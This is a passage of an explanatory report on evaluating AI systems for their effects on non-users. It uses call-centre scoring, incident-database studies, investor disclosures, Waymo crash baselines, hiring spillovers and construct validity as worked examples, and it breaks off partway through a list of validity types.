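# Evaluating AI systems for their effects on people other than their users

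## People affected by AI systems they do not use

Most evaluations of AI systems look at how well they serve their users, such as whether a chatbot answers correctly or a coding assistant writes code that runs. But many AI systems mainly affect other people. Employers use them to monitor staff and schedule shifts, recruiters use them to sort applicants, and people ask chatbots how to handle difficult colleagues. Evaluating a system's effects on these other people means finding out how it changes their pay, health, prospects or reputation, for better or worse, compared with what would have happened without it.

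### Roles and terms

Suppose a software company sells a program that transcribes the calls in a call centre and scores each agent, the employee on the phone, for tone, speed and adherence to the script. A bank installs the program, and its team leaders use the scores to decide which agents to coach, promote or dismiss. The software company is the developer, the organisation that builds or supplies the system. The bank is the deployer, the organisation that puts it to use. The team leader is the user, the person who chooses to work with the system and acts on its output. The agent is an affected person, someone whose life the system changes although they neither run it nor choose to use it. The customer is arguably an affected person too, since the program also processes the customer's voice, and the call may go differently because the agent is thinking about the score.

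Algorithmic management is the use of software to do managers' work, such as assigning tasks, setting shifts or judging performance, whether or not the software uses AI.

Other sources define the roles differently, which matters when comparing their numbers. The AI Incident Database, a public archive of reports about AI failures, counts anyone who selected, authorised or intentionally used the system as a deployer. Under that definition, the bank and the team leader are both deployers.

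Four terms for testing also need definitions. An evaluation is a systematic assessment. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to a model's behaviour in context, and an evaluation of effects on people also covers the consequences of that behaviour. A benchmark is a standard set of data, tasks and metrics that makes evaluations comparable across models and over time. An audit examines a system or its results against a stated standard, whether the organisation, its contractor or an outsider carries it out. An impact assessment is a structured study, made before or during deployment, of whom a system may affect and how. The bank could have an excellent benchmark score for transcription and a clean audit of its data handling without knowing whether its agents have slept worse since it introduced the program.

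### Choice marks the line better than contact

Some ordinary cases are hard to classify if affected people are defined as those who never interact with the system. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction between "interacting" stakeholders, who deal with a system directly and intentionally, and "non-interacting" stakeholders, who do not.

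A job applicant who answers an AI interviewer's questions over a webcam interacts with the system directly. But the employer chose the system and receives the result, and an applicant who declines the interview gives up the chance at the job. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, call people in this position "participants", meaning people who have to engage with AI-enabled software because they are engaged in some other process, such as applying for a job.

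A gig driver who accepts trips through an app and follows its map is a user in the everyday sense. But the app also sets his pay, and he cannot decline its pricing and keep the work. He is best described as a user of the map and an affected person with respect to pay, so a person's role depends on which function of the system is being evaluated. He could move to a rival platform if his city has one, but it may well set pay in the same way.

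A patient whose doctor uses an AI scribe, a program that listens to the consultation and drafts the notes, is a milder case. If the doctor asks her permission, she has some choice, although refusing may be hard because she depends on the doctor for treatment. She mainly lacks a way to check the notes, and a mistake in them can reach her next doctor.

A pedestrian near a driverless car has no dealings with the system, and can avoid it only by staying off the street. Richards and colleagues would place the pedestrian in "the public", people whom a system harms during ordinary civic life that they cannot opt out of. The child of a worker whose employer schedules shifts by software is even further removed from the system, and may not know it exists. If the software moves the parent's shift from morning to evening at a day's notice, it also changes the child's evening.

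Direct contact with an AI system is a poor basis for classifying these people. It groups the job applicant and the driver with the satisfied chatbot subscriber, puts the pedestrian and the child in the other group, and leaves the patient somewhere in between. For all of them except the subscriber, someone else chose the system, and they can't avoid it without losing something else. A workable test is to ask what a person loses by refusing the system. A subscriber who cancels a chatbot loses only the chatbot, while the applicant loses a chance at a job, the driver loses his income, and the pedestrian loses the use of the road.

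The test leaves a grey area. An employee whose firm orders her to draft letters with a chatbot acts on its output like any other user, but she cannot stop using it. It makes sense to treat her as a user when evaluating the quality of the drafts, and as an affected person when evaluating what the tool does to her workload. The consequences of refusing vary in severity, so membership of the group is a matter of degree. Still, the test has a practical use that a test based on contact lacks, because whether people can leave also determines whether a harm will show up in the figures that a seller watches.

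### Whom the recorded incidents harmed

Researchers have no complete count of AI harms, but they do have databases of incidents, meaning events in which an AI system leads to harm. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) quotes the definition by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. That definition covers injury to health, damage to property and breaches of laws that protect labour rights, so harm to a monitored worker can qualify.

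Li and colleagues collected 499 incidents involving generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video, from the AI Incident Database and a similar repository called AIAAIC. Two of them coded the incidents by hand, recording up to two harmed groups for each. Most incidents harmed people or groups who had not interacted with the system, and the largest of these groups was individuals other than the end user. Much of this harm was deception and abuse using deepfakes. Malicious use was involved in 198 incidents, and the most frequent harm was impersonation or identity theft, at 108. When a system harmed people who did interact with it, the most common failure was hallucination, in which the system presents false statements as facts.

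Richards and colleagues found that harm was spread more evenly across groups in all 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of March 2025. The public was harmed in 39% of them, users in 35% and vulnerable individuals in 34%. These categories overlap (a child harmed at school counts as both vulnerable and a member of the public), so the percentages cannot be added together. One can conclude only that users and the public were harmed in a similar number of incidents.

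An earlier analysis, *Decoding Real-World Artificial Intelligence Incidents* (Velázquez and colleagues, 2024), suggests the opposite. It used large language models to classify 639 incidents and, according to Li and colleagues, found that the vast majority harmed the person directly interacting with the system.

Much of the conflict comes from the samples. Velázquez and colleagues included all kinds of AI, while Li and colleagues included only generative AI. Among incidents involving older kinds of AI, Richards and colleagues count 174 in which a large technology company both developed and deployed the system and users were harmed, mostly involving social media, along with 41 Tesla crashes. Deepfakes, by contrast, make up 80% of the incidents in which neither the developer nor the deployer is known. Incidents involving generated media have also become more common in the databases. Reports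 of AI incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, as Booth (2026) wrote in *TIME*, and according to the MIT AI Risk Repository, systems that generate images, voices or video now account for around half of reported incidents. A later sample will therefore contain more victims who did not use the system. Li and colleagues also attribute the disagreement to the difference between generative and traditional AI, citing a 2024 study of speech generators by Hutiri and colleagues in which most harms also fell on people other than the user.

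Definitions probably explain some of the difference too. People count as "directly interacting" with an AI system if they have contact with it, whether or not they chose it. This includes an applicant facing an AI interviewer and a driver whose app withholds a fare. Most of the people harmed in the 639 incidents could therefore have interacted with the AI even if many of them had no say in the matter. Li and colleagues' account of the earlier work doesn't include enough detail to tell how many would be classified differently under a definition based on choice.

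None of the three studies measures how often AI harms anyone. The databases rely on press coverage, and journalists prefer surprising or controversial stories. The OECD's monitor, for example, detects events in a feed of more than 150,000 news articles a day, according to the *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Richards and colleagues add that the reports in the AI Incident Database are almost exclusively in English and that a handful of submitters, most of them editors, supplied hundreds each. Li and colleagues suspect that the press over-reports deepfake impersonation, which the public understands, and under-reports the unsanctioned use of AI at work, which people hide. They also coded the worst case when a report left the harm unclear, so some of the harms they recorded may never have happened.

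The databases that Li and colleagues used can also miss workplace harms, because they define an incident as a single event, while the harms of a bad schedule or a stressful score build up over months. A warehouse worker who loses an hour of sleep a week because of a roster has no date or sum of money to report, unlike the victim of a deepfake fraud. Job loss and labour exploitation each appear once in the 499 incidents. This is partly because the sample covers generative AI, which employers generally do not use for scheduling, but the low count does not show that the rate of harm is low.

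*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) includes a model report form with separate fields for the number of users and the number of non-users affected. If incident databases adopted the form and agreed on who counts as a user, future studies might measure the same thing, even if their results still differed.

### The argument from the lack of exit

The case for evaluating effects on affected people separately starts with the fact that companies learn from their users when a product is bad. A subscriber who finds a chatbot useless cancels, and a hospital whose doctors dislike their scribe software does not renew the contract. The developer loses revenue each time, and cancellations, renewals and satisfaction ratings together give it a rough, ongoing measure of how well it serves its users.

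Affected people often have no such option. The call-centre agent cannot cancel the bank's contract. She can escape the score by resigning, but she would also lose her wage, and a rejected applicant has no job to resign from.

The system can therefore harm agents without lowering any figure that the developer or the bank tracks, and the harm may raise some. If the score makes agents skip the pause between calls, they take more calls per hour, the team leaders are satisfied and the bank renews. Economists call a cost that falls on someone outside a transaction an externality, and this would be one, even though the agents work where the system is used.

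And if companies mainly test what affects their sales, nobody in this chain has a reason to look for the harm. It will not show up in sales or satisfaction data, so someone has to measure the agents' own outcomes.

The argument's premise about exit is true only to a degree. Staff who resign are expensive to replace, and a bank that loses a third of its agents in a year will ask why. But a resignation is a late signal that may also reflect pay, the commute or the manager, and it reaches the bank rather than the software company. Users cannot always leave either, for instance when all their files are in one system. The argument also gives no reason to expect harm in particular, since market data miss benefits to affected people just as easily. A patient may gain a good deal from a doctor who looks at her instead of at a keyboard, and the price of the scribe will not reflect that.

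Li and colleagues make a related argument about accountability. They reason that people who choose to enjoy a technology's benefits ordinarily take on its risks too, which gives them a motive to be careful, but that in the incidents they studied, the benefits and the risks fell on different people. Their data support only part of this argument, because they coded harms but not benefits. They assume that outsiders miss out on the benefits of generative AI, which is plausible for the victims of deepfakes.

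### Whether lawsuits and fines return the cost to the firm

An economist might reply that ceasing to use a product is not the only way to put pressure on the company behind it. People harmed by a system can sue, regulators can fine the company, and customers can leave if its reputation suffers. If harm to outsiders eventually costs the company money, the company has its own reason to look for that harm, and separate evaluation adds little.

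Harm to others has sometimes become a financial risk for the company responsible. Meta paid $650 million to settle an Illinois privacy case over face recognition on Facebook, and switched the feature off in November 2021, within eight months of the court's approval of the settlement. Cruise, a driverless-car company, recalled the software of all 950 of its vehicles after an accident in October 2023. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) mentions both cases and tests whether such harm reliably becomes a financial risk by examining what companies tell their investors. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must disclose their material risks, meaning those that a reasonable investor would consider important, and face liability for misstating them. If harm to others reliably becomes a financial risk, it should appear in these filings.

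The researchers gathered 9,001 incidents from three databases and 18,229 filings by 328 companies that provided or deployed the systems involved. Large language models sorted the incidents and the filings' passages about risk into the same 24 types, with checks by human coders. For 1,901 incidents, the company had filed both before and after, so the researchers could check whether it had named that type of risk beforehand and whether it did so in its next filing.

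For half of the incidents (950), the company's filings did not name the risk type before or after the incident. For 44.5%, the filings named it both before and after, and for only 5% the company added it afterwards. Companies disclosed the risk type behind 67% of "system failures", in which a system makes errors, breaks down or comes under attack, but only 2% of "social system harms", which damage public information, democratic processes or the distribution of power. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and the filings of Alphabet, Google's parent company, included that type of risk. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut the traffic of independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80%, and Alphabet's filings did not include a matching risk.

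The contrast is not between users and affected people, because Allmendinger and colleagues use the term "AI subject" for anyone a system harms, and the student was a user of Gemini. Neither category covers most of what happens to workers and applicants. Discrimination and employment risks lie in a middle band, together with privacy, toxic content and unsafe use, where companies failed to disclose between 55 and 64% of incidents of each type. Across that band, the undisclosed share fell from 76% before 2024 to 30% since. The researchers link this change to the spread of AI after ChatGPT's release, not to any single law. A defender of the objection can fairly point to the fall, since companies seem to be disclosing the risk where an identifiable person has a legal claim.

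Companies describe these risks in general terms, however. Almost half of the valid matches between incidents and filings rest on a broad sentence about the company's AI as a whole, and only 1% of the incidents led a company to revise its text to refer to what had happened. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. (*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), which analyzed 202 privacy and ethics incidents, also found too little reporting by developers.) Companies had disclosed the risk type beforehand in 58% of incidents when they provided the system, but in 24% when they only deployed it, as employers usually do. Amazon's filings included the relevant risk type for 8 of its 150 incidents, which include injuries to workers.

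The filings reveal little about what harms cost companies. An undisclosed harm may have cost the company nothing, too little to matter to investors in a company of its size, or a substantial amount that the company kept quiet. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest the second explanation for Amazon and Apple. They observed disclosures, not costs, and say they cannot tell the three explanations apart, though they think the first is most likely for social system harms. Disclosure is also weak evidence that a harm was costly, because a company can list a risk as a precaution before it has paid anything. In addition, 6,771 of the 9,001 incidents involved no company registered with the Commission, so OpenAI, for example, is outside the sample. The filings do show that an outsider cannot learn what AI does to people by reading what companies tell their investors.

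Another weakness of the objection is that people have to know a system harmed them before they can sue. An applicant whom a program ranked last sees only a rejection and cannot compare it with other people's. A regulator needs evidence of a pattern before it can impose a fine. Courts and regulators may well make the firm pay for the harm once somebody has measured it, so they are a reason to evaluate systems rather than a substitute for evaluation.

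### What developers and outside researchers evaluate now

Reuel and colleagues surveyed existing evaluations in 186 reports that developers published when releasing a model and 248 sources that appeared later, 211 of them wholly by outsiders. They looked for seven topics: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental cost, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content. They scored each report from 0 to 3 on each topic, where 0 means no evaluation, 1 a vague mention, 2 a concrete result with little explanation of method, and 3 enough detail to understand the result properly.

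Outside evaluations averaged 2.64. Release reports scored far lower, averaging 0.77 for academic developers, 0.56 for companies and 0.36 for government bodies. The gap is real, but the sampling exaggerates it, because the sample included outside studies only if they evaluated one of these topics and included release reports whether they did or not. The scores also measure how fully an evaluation was reported, so a badly designed test can score a 3 if it is fully described.

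The pattern across topics fits the argument from the lack of exit fairly well. Sensitive content received the most consistent attention, and one of the ten developers' representatives the researchers interviewed said that companies focus on toxic output because they worry about their reputation. Labour conditions for data workers and moderators, who are not customers, came up in 8% of release reports, and outsiders could do little to fill the gap because only the developer knows whom it hired and on what terms. Reporting on environmental impact fell markedly after the third quarter of 2023, but the earlier reports show that developers can do it. Another interviewee said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us." This is close to what one would expect from the argument, although the researchers interviewed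 only ten people, who spoke anonymously about their own employers.

Even these scores measure models rather than effects on people. Reuel and colleagues took their topics from a two-level taxonomy. The first level covers properties that a tester can assess in a model before deployment. The second covers effects on people and society that depend on deployment, including effects on inequality, trust and labour. They left out the second level because assessing these effects requires knowledge of the setting that the developer of a general model often lacks. That limit is reasonable for a survey of model reports, but it excludes most of what matters to an affected person. Li and colleagues similarly conclude from the incidents that tests of a model's capabilities mostly address harms to the people who interact with it, while harms to everyone else arise largely from how people use it.

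A developer could score 3 on all seven topics without anyone learning more about how its program affects the call-centre agent. How the bank uses the program's scores determines whether she earns less, calls in sick more often or leaves sooner than she would have without the program. The bank also holds the payroll and absence records that could be used to check for these effects.

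## Measuring an effect: compared with what, and counting whom

Suppose the bank's absence records show that its call-centre agents took an average of nine sick days in the year after the bank started using the scoring program. You can't tell from that figure alone whether the program made anyone ill, because the agents might have taken as many sick days without it, or fewer, or more. An effect is the difference between what happens to a person with the system and what would have happened to the same person without it. Measuring an effect therefore requires a comparison, and the result depends on what the evaluator compares the system with and whose outcomes the evaluator counts.

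### The missing half of the comparison

Statisticians write this definition in the notation of potential outcomes. Let Yᵢ(1) stand for the outcome of person i if she works under the system, and Yᵢ(0) for her outcome over the same period if she does not. The effect on her is then

Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)

If an agent would take nine sick days with the program and six without it, the program's effect on her is three extra sick days. This effect is counterfactual because only one of the two outcomes happens, so her records can show nine days or six, but never both. Her absences from the previous year can't reliably replace the missing number, since a bad flu season or a new manager may also have changed how many days she took.

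An evaluator can still estimate the average effect over many people. If the bank randomly assigns 200 of its 400 agents to the program, the two groups would have had about the same number of sick days without it, with any difference due to chance. The agents without the program can therefore stand in for the missing outcomes of the agents with it, and the difference between the two groups' averages estimates the program's average effect. This difference doesn't show which agents the program affected. An average of one extra sick day could mean one more day for everybody, or ten more for a tenth of the staff and none for the rest.

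Software makes part of the problem easier, because an employer can run its old and new screening programs on the same application and see both decisions. It could not do this with a recruiter who has already read the file. But the comparison shows only what each program would have decided. Nobody can observe what an applicant rejected by the new program would have been earning two years later if it had not rejected her.

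### Four baselines for one program

"Without the system" can mean several things, so the evaluator has to choose one as the baseline for comparison. For the call centre, the baseline could be human judgment, with team leaders listening to a few calls and assessing the agents themselves. It could be the older software, perhaps a program that measured only the length of calls. It could also be the best available alternative, meaning whatever else the bank could have bought or organised for similar money. Finally, it could be no tool at all, with nobody scoring the calls.

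Suppose the new program wrongly marks 6 of every 100 competent agents as poor performers. Team leaders wrongly marked 10, and the older program 7. A rival product would wrongly mark 3, and with no scoring there would be no wrong marks. The bank can truthfully report that the program wrongly marks four fewer agents per hundred than its team leaders did, and a union can truthfully report that it wrongly marks three more than the rival product would and six more than no scoring would.

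The right baseline depends on the question. To learn how the program changed the agents' lives, the evaluator needs to compare it with what the bank would otherwise have done, which is usually its previous practice, unless it was about to replace that anyway. The best available alternative matters more to a bank deciding what to buy. "No tool" is easy to forget as a baseline, although it often describes the past most accurately. A team leader who listened to five calls a month left hundreds unscored, so comparing the software with human scoring of every call would misrepresent what happened before.

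How we judge a real accident depends on the same choice. On 23 January 2026, a driverless taxi run by Alphabet's Waymo hit a child who had run out from behind a parked car near a school in Santa Monica, California. The car had braked from about 17 mph to about 6 mph before hitting the child, who reported minor injuries, according to Hawkins (2026), in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* (2026), an essay in a transport newsletter, sets out the rival baselines. The car probably did well compared with the average driver, a group that includes people who are drunk, tired or texting, because a person would have braked later and hit the child harder. Waymo also uses a stricter baseline, an imaginary driver who is never impaired and always watches the road. Philip Koopman, an engineer who has long studied the safety of self-driving cars,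 prefers a "careful and competent" driver, who would have slowed down before any child appeared because of the double-parked cars and the crossing guard. If the Waymo did not do so, the crash counts as a failure on Koopman's baseline.

Changing Lanes is largely sympathetic to Koopman's standard but points out that if a stricter test keeps the cars off the road for longer, people will drive those miles instead, some of them drunk. The essay proposes fixed rules where the danger is obvious beforehand, such as in school zones at drop-off time. Elsewhere, it proposes full disclosure after an incident, without a presumption of fault.

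### Being worse off and being owed something

Koopman's careful driver is closer to a statement of what a child may expect from anyone driving past a school than to a prediction of who would otherwise have been driving. On the counterfactual view, a system harms a person if she ends up worse off than she would have been without it. Koopman's standard fits a rival view, on which a person can be wronged by getting less than she is owed, whatever would have happened otherwise.

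Suppose a recruiter would have rejected an applicant because of her ethnicity, and the employer replaces him with a program that rejects her for the same reason. She gets no interview either way, so the counterfactual effect is zero. Yet the employer has plainly wronged her, and it would hardly be a defence that the recruiter would have done the same. Or suppose a delivery app raises a driver's pay from £8 to £9 an hour where the legal minimum is £12. The driver earns £1 an hour more than before, but still £3 less than the law requires.

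A defender of the counterfactual view can reply that these cases involve wrongs without harms, and that an evaluator of effects should consider only harms. The defender could also change the baseline and compare the driver's £9 with the £12 that a law-abiding company would have paid. That gives the expected answer, a loss of £3, but the defender has then conceded most of the argument, because the baseline is now what the driver is owed rather than what would have happened.

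One difficulty with the entitlement view is that somebody has to decide what people are owed. The law settles this for minimum pay and, in many places, for rest breaks. It is less settled how much notice a worker should get of a changed shift, or whether a rejected applicant should get an explanation. A simple count of people below the line also misses improvements that leave them below it. If an app raises a thousand drivers' pay from £4 to £11 an hour, the number below £12 stays the same, even though withdrawing the app would make every one of them poorer.

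An evaluator who takes the counterfactual view measures changes against a comparison group. The entitlement view requires a written standard instead of a comparison group, and the evaluator counts the people whose treatment falls short of it. For the drivers, both calculations can start from the same payroll data. Evaluators have good reason to do both, because the first would miss the applicant whom the recruiter would have rejected anyway, and the second would miss a worker whose pay falls from £20 an hour to £13 but still meets the standard.

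### Pedestrians, cyclists and the average driver

Driverless cars allow an unusually good comparison with human drivers in their effects on bystanders, because police already record the crashes that human drivers have. Waymo publishes a running comparison for its fleet. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They had 7 injury-causing crashes involving pedestrians, compared with 93 expected of human drivers over the same distance (93% fewer), and 9 involving cyclists, compared with 65 (86% fewer). These counts include crashes that were someone else's fault. Waymo records the worst injury to anyone in the crash, inside or outside the car, because counting only its own passengers would leave out the people its cars hit.

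To build the human benchmark, Waymo's researchers took police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the areas where the cars operate. They kept only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road the cars used, which excluded freeways. They counted crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a collision between two human drivers involves two vehicles, while Waymo's figures count only its own car. A federal agency estimates that people never report 32% of injury crashes to the police, so the researchers raised the human figure to account for them. They also gave more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most, since dense districts generally have more crashes per mile. They published the method, with results for the first 56.7 million miles, in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*.

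An outside study supports the overall result but cannot yet settle the result for bystanders. In *Rise of the machines*, written for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) examined reports from 2021 to 2024 of 736 crashes involving several companies' self-driving cars. They judged that a reasonable person would have reported about 22% of these crashes to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas.

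One of those crashes involved a pedestrian and three involved cyclists. At the human rate, about four would have involved pedestrians and two or three would have involved cyclists. Waymo's pedestrian crash rate was 0.24 times the human rate (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 1.69), and its cyclist crash rate was 1.19 times the human rate (0.38 to 3.69). Both intervals include large reductions and substantial increases in crashes.

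The two sources also use very different human baselines. Waymo's benchmark works out at about 0.34 pedestrian crashes per million miles, and the one Teoh and colleagues used at about 0.08. The allowance for unreported crashes explains part of the gap, and geography probably explains most of the rest. Teoh and colleagues averaged over whole urbanised areas, while Waymo weighted its benchmark towards the districts where its cars operate. When both sources include the allowance, their human rates for all injury crashes nearly match in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but Waymo's is more than three times as high in San Francisco.

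Applying the human crash rates from Teoh and colleagues to Waymo's latest mileage, with the allowance for unreported crashes, lowers the expected number of pedestrian crashes from 93 to about 34 and of cyclist crashes from 65 to about 20. By this rough calculation, Waymo's reductions would be about 79% for pedestrians and 55% for cyclists. Waymo's weighting is the better guide to what would have happened if people had driven the same miles, because people walk, cycle and crash more in dense districts. Waymo's cars have fewer crashes than expected on either baseline, but the size of the reduction for cyclists depends heavily on which baseline is used.

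One criticism of Waymo's figures has little bearing on bystanders, since an empty car is as dangerous to a pedestrian as a full one. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, objects that 45% of the crashes Waymo reports involved a car with no passengers, which lowers the injury rate because there are fewer people to hurt. Hawkins reports that Waymo accepts this is part of the benefit but doubts that it explains the large reduction.

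Koopman's point about deaths is harder to answer. In The New Republic's *Waymos Aren't Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, he says Waymo will need about a billion miles before anyone can compare fatalities. Americans drive around 3.2 trillion miles a year and about 36,640 people die on the roads, or roughly three deaths per 271 million miles, which is too few for a reliable comparison. He adds that most of Waymo's miles come from places with fairly good driving conditions.

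The results also cover only one company. A defender of Waymo's record, quoted in The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, agreed that the analysis would be more credible if it came from someone other than Waymo. Teoh and colleagues have since done some independent analysis, but they could calculate crash rates only for Waymo because its competitors publish little or nothing about their mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage data by comparing the mix of crash types across all the companies that report to the federal government. This method can show that a smaller share of one company's crashes happen at junctions, but it can't show whether that company's crashes are rare.

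The average driver is the baseline partly because data exist for that comparison. Waymo explains that nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate a crash rate for them. Public data are also missing for taxi and ride-hailing drivers, whom a robotaxi most directly replaces.

Crash rates omit other effects on bystanders. In early March 2026 a Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, and Hawkins notes that such delays rarely show up in the federal data. Teoh and colleagues say robotaxis could add to traffic. Nearly half of the driverless Waymos in the crashes they analysed had nobody on board. If the cars add enough miles, the number of pedestrians hit can rise even if the rate per mile falls.

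### When one applicant's gain is another's loss

A passenger who takes a robotaxi instead of the bus adds a car to streets that other people cross. Economists call this a spillover, meaning that one person's use of the system changes another person's outcome. Spillovers are especially important where people compete for a fixed number of places, as in hiring.

Suppose an employer has 1,000 applicants and 100 interviews to offer. It buys a new screening program, which chooses 70 of the people the old one would have chosen and replaces the other 30. One applicant in ten still gets an interview, so the mean effect on interviews is zero, but 30 people have lost an interview and 30 others have gained one. An evaluator who looked only at the mean would miss these changes. To judge the new program, the evaluator would have to know who lost interviews and whether they found others elsewhere.

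Randomising by person is the standard way to supply the missing half of the comparison, but here it can produce a badly wrong estimate. Suppose the employer randomly assigns 500 applicants to the new program and 500 to the old one, then invites the 100 with the highest scores to interview. The new program happens to give higher scores, so its group gets 70 of the interviews and the other group gets 30. The interview rates are 14% and 6%, so the new program seems to raise an applicant's chances of an interview by eight percentage points.

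But there were only 100 interviews. Each group could have expected 50 without the new program, so the first group gained 20 interviews that the second group lost. Half of the eight-point difference is the first group's gain, and the other half is the second group's loss, even though that group was supposed to show what happens without the program. If the employer then uses the new program for everyone, the average gain disappears, because 1,000 people are again competing for 100 interviews. Reserving 50 interviews for each group would not solve the problem, because both rates would be 10% no matter how many people gained or lost an interview because of the program.

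The trial fails because its analysis assumes that a person's outcome does not depend on whether other people receive the treatment, which statisticians call "no interference". Where people compete, the notation needs a second term for the share of people treated. Yᵢ(0, 0) is an untreated applicant's outcome when nobody is treated, and Yᵢ(0, 0.5) is the same applicant's outcome when half of the applicants are treated but they are not. An ordinary trial that treats half of the applicants observes only Yᵢ(0, 0.5) for the untreated group, but the analysis uses it as if it were Yᵢ(0, 0).

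Researchers can fix this by randomly assigning each of many separate markets a share of people to treat, from none to all, and then randomly choosing whom to treat within each market. People in markets with no treatment show what would have happened without the programme. Comparing them with untreated people in partly treated markets gives the spillover. Markets where everyone is treated show what a general rollout would do.

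Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, used this design to study job-search help for young, educated job seekers in France. They randomly assigned each of 235 local labour markets to have 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its eligible job seekers offered the help, then randomly chose which individuals would get the offer. Eight months later, stable jobs were significantly more common among the people offered help than among those not chosen. In an ordinary trial, researchers would have stopped at this comparison and judged the programme a success.

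The gains did not last, and the variation across markets suggests that they came partly at the expense of eligible job seekers who were left out. Displacement was strongest in weak labour markets and where participants competed mainly with other educated workers. Crépon and colleagues concluded that the programme had very little net benefit. They studied job placement services, but a chatbot that improves some applicants' CVs could displace other applicants in the same way. Field experiments on AI interviews have to deal with the same possibility.

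The design requires many markets, because the evidence on spillovers comes from comparing them. Adding people to a few markets is a poor substitute, and few employers or software companies could vary anything across 235 markets. The markets must also be reasonably separate. If job seekers from a treated town also apply for jobs in an untreated one, they displace people there too, and the measured displacement will be too small.

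### Teams, sites and gradual rollouts

Employers usually install software for a whole team or site, which makes it impractical to randomly assign individuals. A cluster trial instead randomly assigns whole groups, such as offices, to get the program or go without it. The measured effect then includes spillovers between colleagues in the same office, which is appropriate if the question is what happens when a whole office adopts the program. The design suits shift scheduling, where one roster sets everybody's hours. It assumes that the offices do not affect one another, which would be false if workers often moved between them. It also needs many offices, because with only four on each side, one bad manager could decide the result.

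In a staggered rollout, every office gets the program, but on different dates, and the offices still waiting serve as the comparison. Staff may accept this more readily, since no office is left out for good. The comparison assumes that an office's place in the queue is unrelated to how it would have fared without the program. Drawing lots for the order makes that true on average, but a bank that chooses the order itself may well start with the office that has the worst absence record. The comparison also assumes that nobody reacts in advance. If agents hear in April that the program will arrive in May and start looking for other jobs, some of its effect will fall in April, which the evaluator has counted as a month without the program.

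Difference-in-differences, which does not require random assignment, compares the change in a group that received the system with the change in a group that did not. Suppose average sick days rise from six to nine at an office with the system and from five to seven at an office without it. The estimated effect is three minus two, or one extra day. Lasting differences between the offices cancel out, so the offices need not start at the same level. The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that sick days would have risen by the same amount at both offices if neither had received the system. An evaluator can check whether sick days at the two offices moved together in earlier years. If they did, the assumption is more plausible, though not proven.

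Researchers often combine this method with a staggered rollout, and then they must choose comparison offices carefully. An office that has had the program for a year may still be getting worse because of it. If the evaluator uses that office as the "without" case for one that has just started, the calculation subtracts the first office's worsening from the second's. This understates the harm and can even make a real rise in sick days look like a fall.

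## Choosing outcomes that matter to the affected person

The comparisons so far used sick days, mainly because a bank already counts them. But an agent who comes to work ill, or lies awake thinking about her score, may take no more sick days than before. The evaluator therefore has to choose outcomes that matter to the agent, then check that the available figures measure them.

### From a model's output to a person's life

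An AI system affects people in four steps. The model produces an output, someone uses it to make a decision, the decision changes an outcome such as pay, and the outcome changes the affected person's wellbeing, meaning how well her life goes for her. A system can do well at one step and cause harm at the next.

Suppose the call-scoring program transcribes 98% of words correctly, and its ratings of tone agree with those of expert listeners on 95% of calls. Every month, team leaders withhold a £150 bonus from the ten agents with the lowest scores. Some agents work on the bereavement line, where customers call to close a dead relative's account. The program correctly rates their calls as slow and sombre, so these agents lose the bonus month after month. One has savings and hardly notices, while another falls behind on her rent. Testing the program's accuracy would not have revealed this harm.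 Inaccurate ratings, meanwhile, do little harm if team leaders ignore them.

Most published measures of AI ethics assess the model or its output rather than the later effects on people. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures from 257 papers and sorted them by ethical principle, part of the system examined and type of harm. Fairness accounted for 46.4% of the measures, and fairness, transparency, privacy and trust together for about 90%. Of all the measures, 57.3% examined the model, 42.6% its output and 25.4% how users interact with the output, with some measures counted more than once.

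The types of harm were more evenly spread. Harm to relations between people, which includes lost privacy and control, made up 29.2%, harm to society at large 25.9%, and lost resources or opportunities 25.0%. Demeaning portrayals of groups made up 13.1% and worse service for some groups 6.7%. The category for society at large is meant to include socio-economic harm, but all its measures concerned information or the environment.

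Rismani and colleagues found no case of anyone tracing a measurement of one component to a harm that people later experienced. Only 26.9% of the measures came with a criterion for interpreting the result, and no paper discussed using its measure for long-term monitoring. The researchers finished collecting papers in February 2024 and looked only at computing research, so they missed most work on current generative AI, as well as studies in fields such as occupational health, where researchers routinely measure injury and stress.

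### Construct validity and its tests

A bank can count bonuses, but nobody can directly observe health, stress or a teacher's effectiveness. Social scientists call these constructs and infer them from what they can observe. Construct validity is how well a measure captures what it is said to measure. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought this idea into computing. It argues that many of the harms that fairness researchers discuss come from a mismatch between a construct and its measure.

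A measure should first be reliable, meaning that repeated measurements of something unchanged should agree. Many American school districts score teachers by the change in their pupils' test results. One New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, although his teaching is unlikely to have changed that much.

Jacobs and Wallach then distinguish seven aspects of validity. Take sick days as a measure of the agents' health:

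- **Face validity:** the figures look plausible.
- **Content validity:** the measure covers the whole construct and nothing else. Sick days miss the agent who works through a migraine and include the one who stays at home with a sick child.
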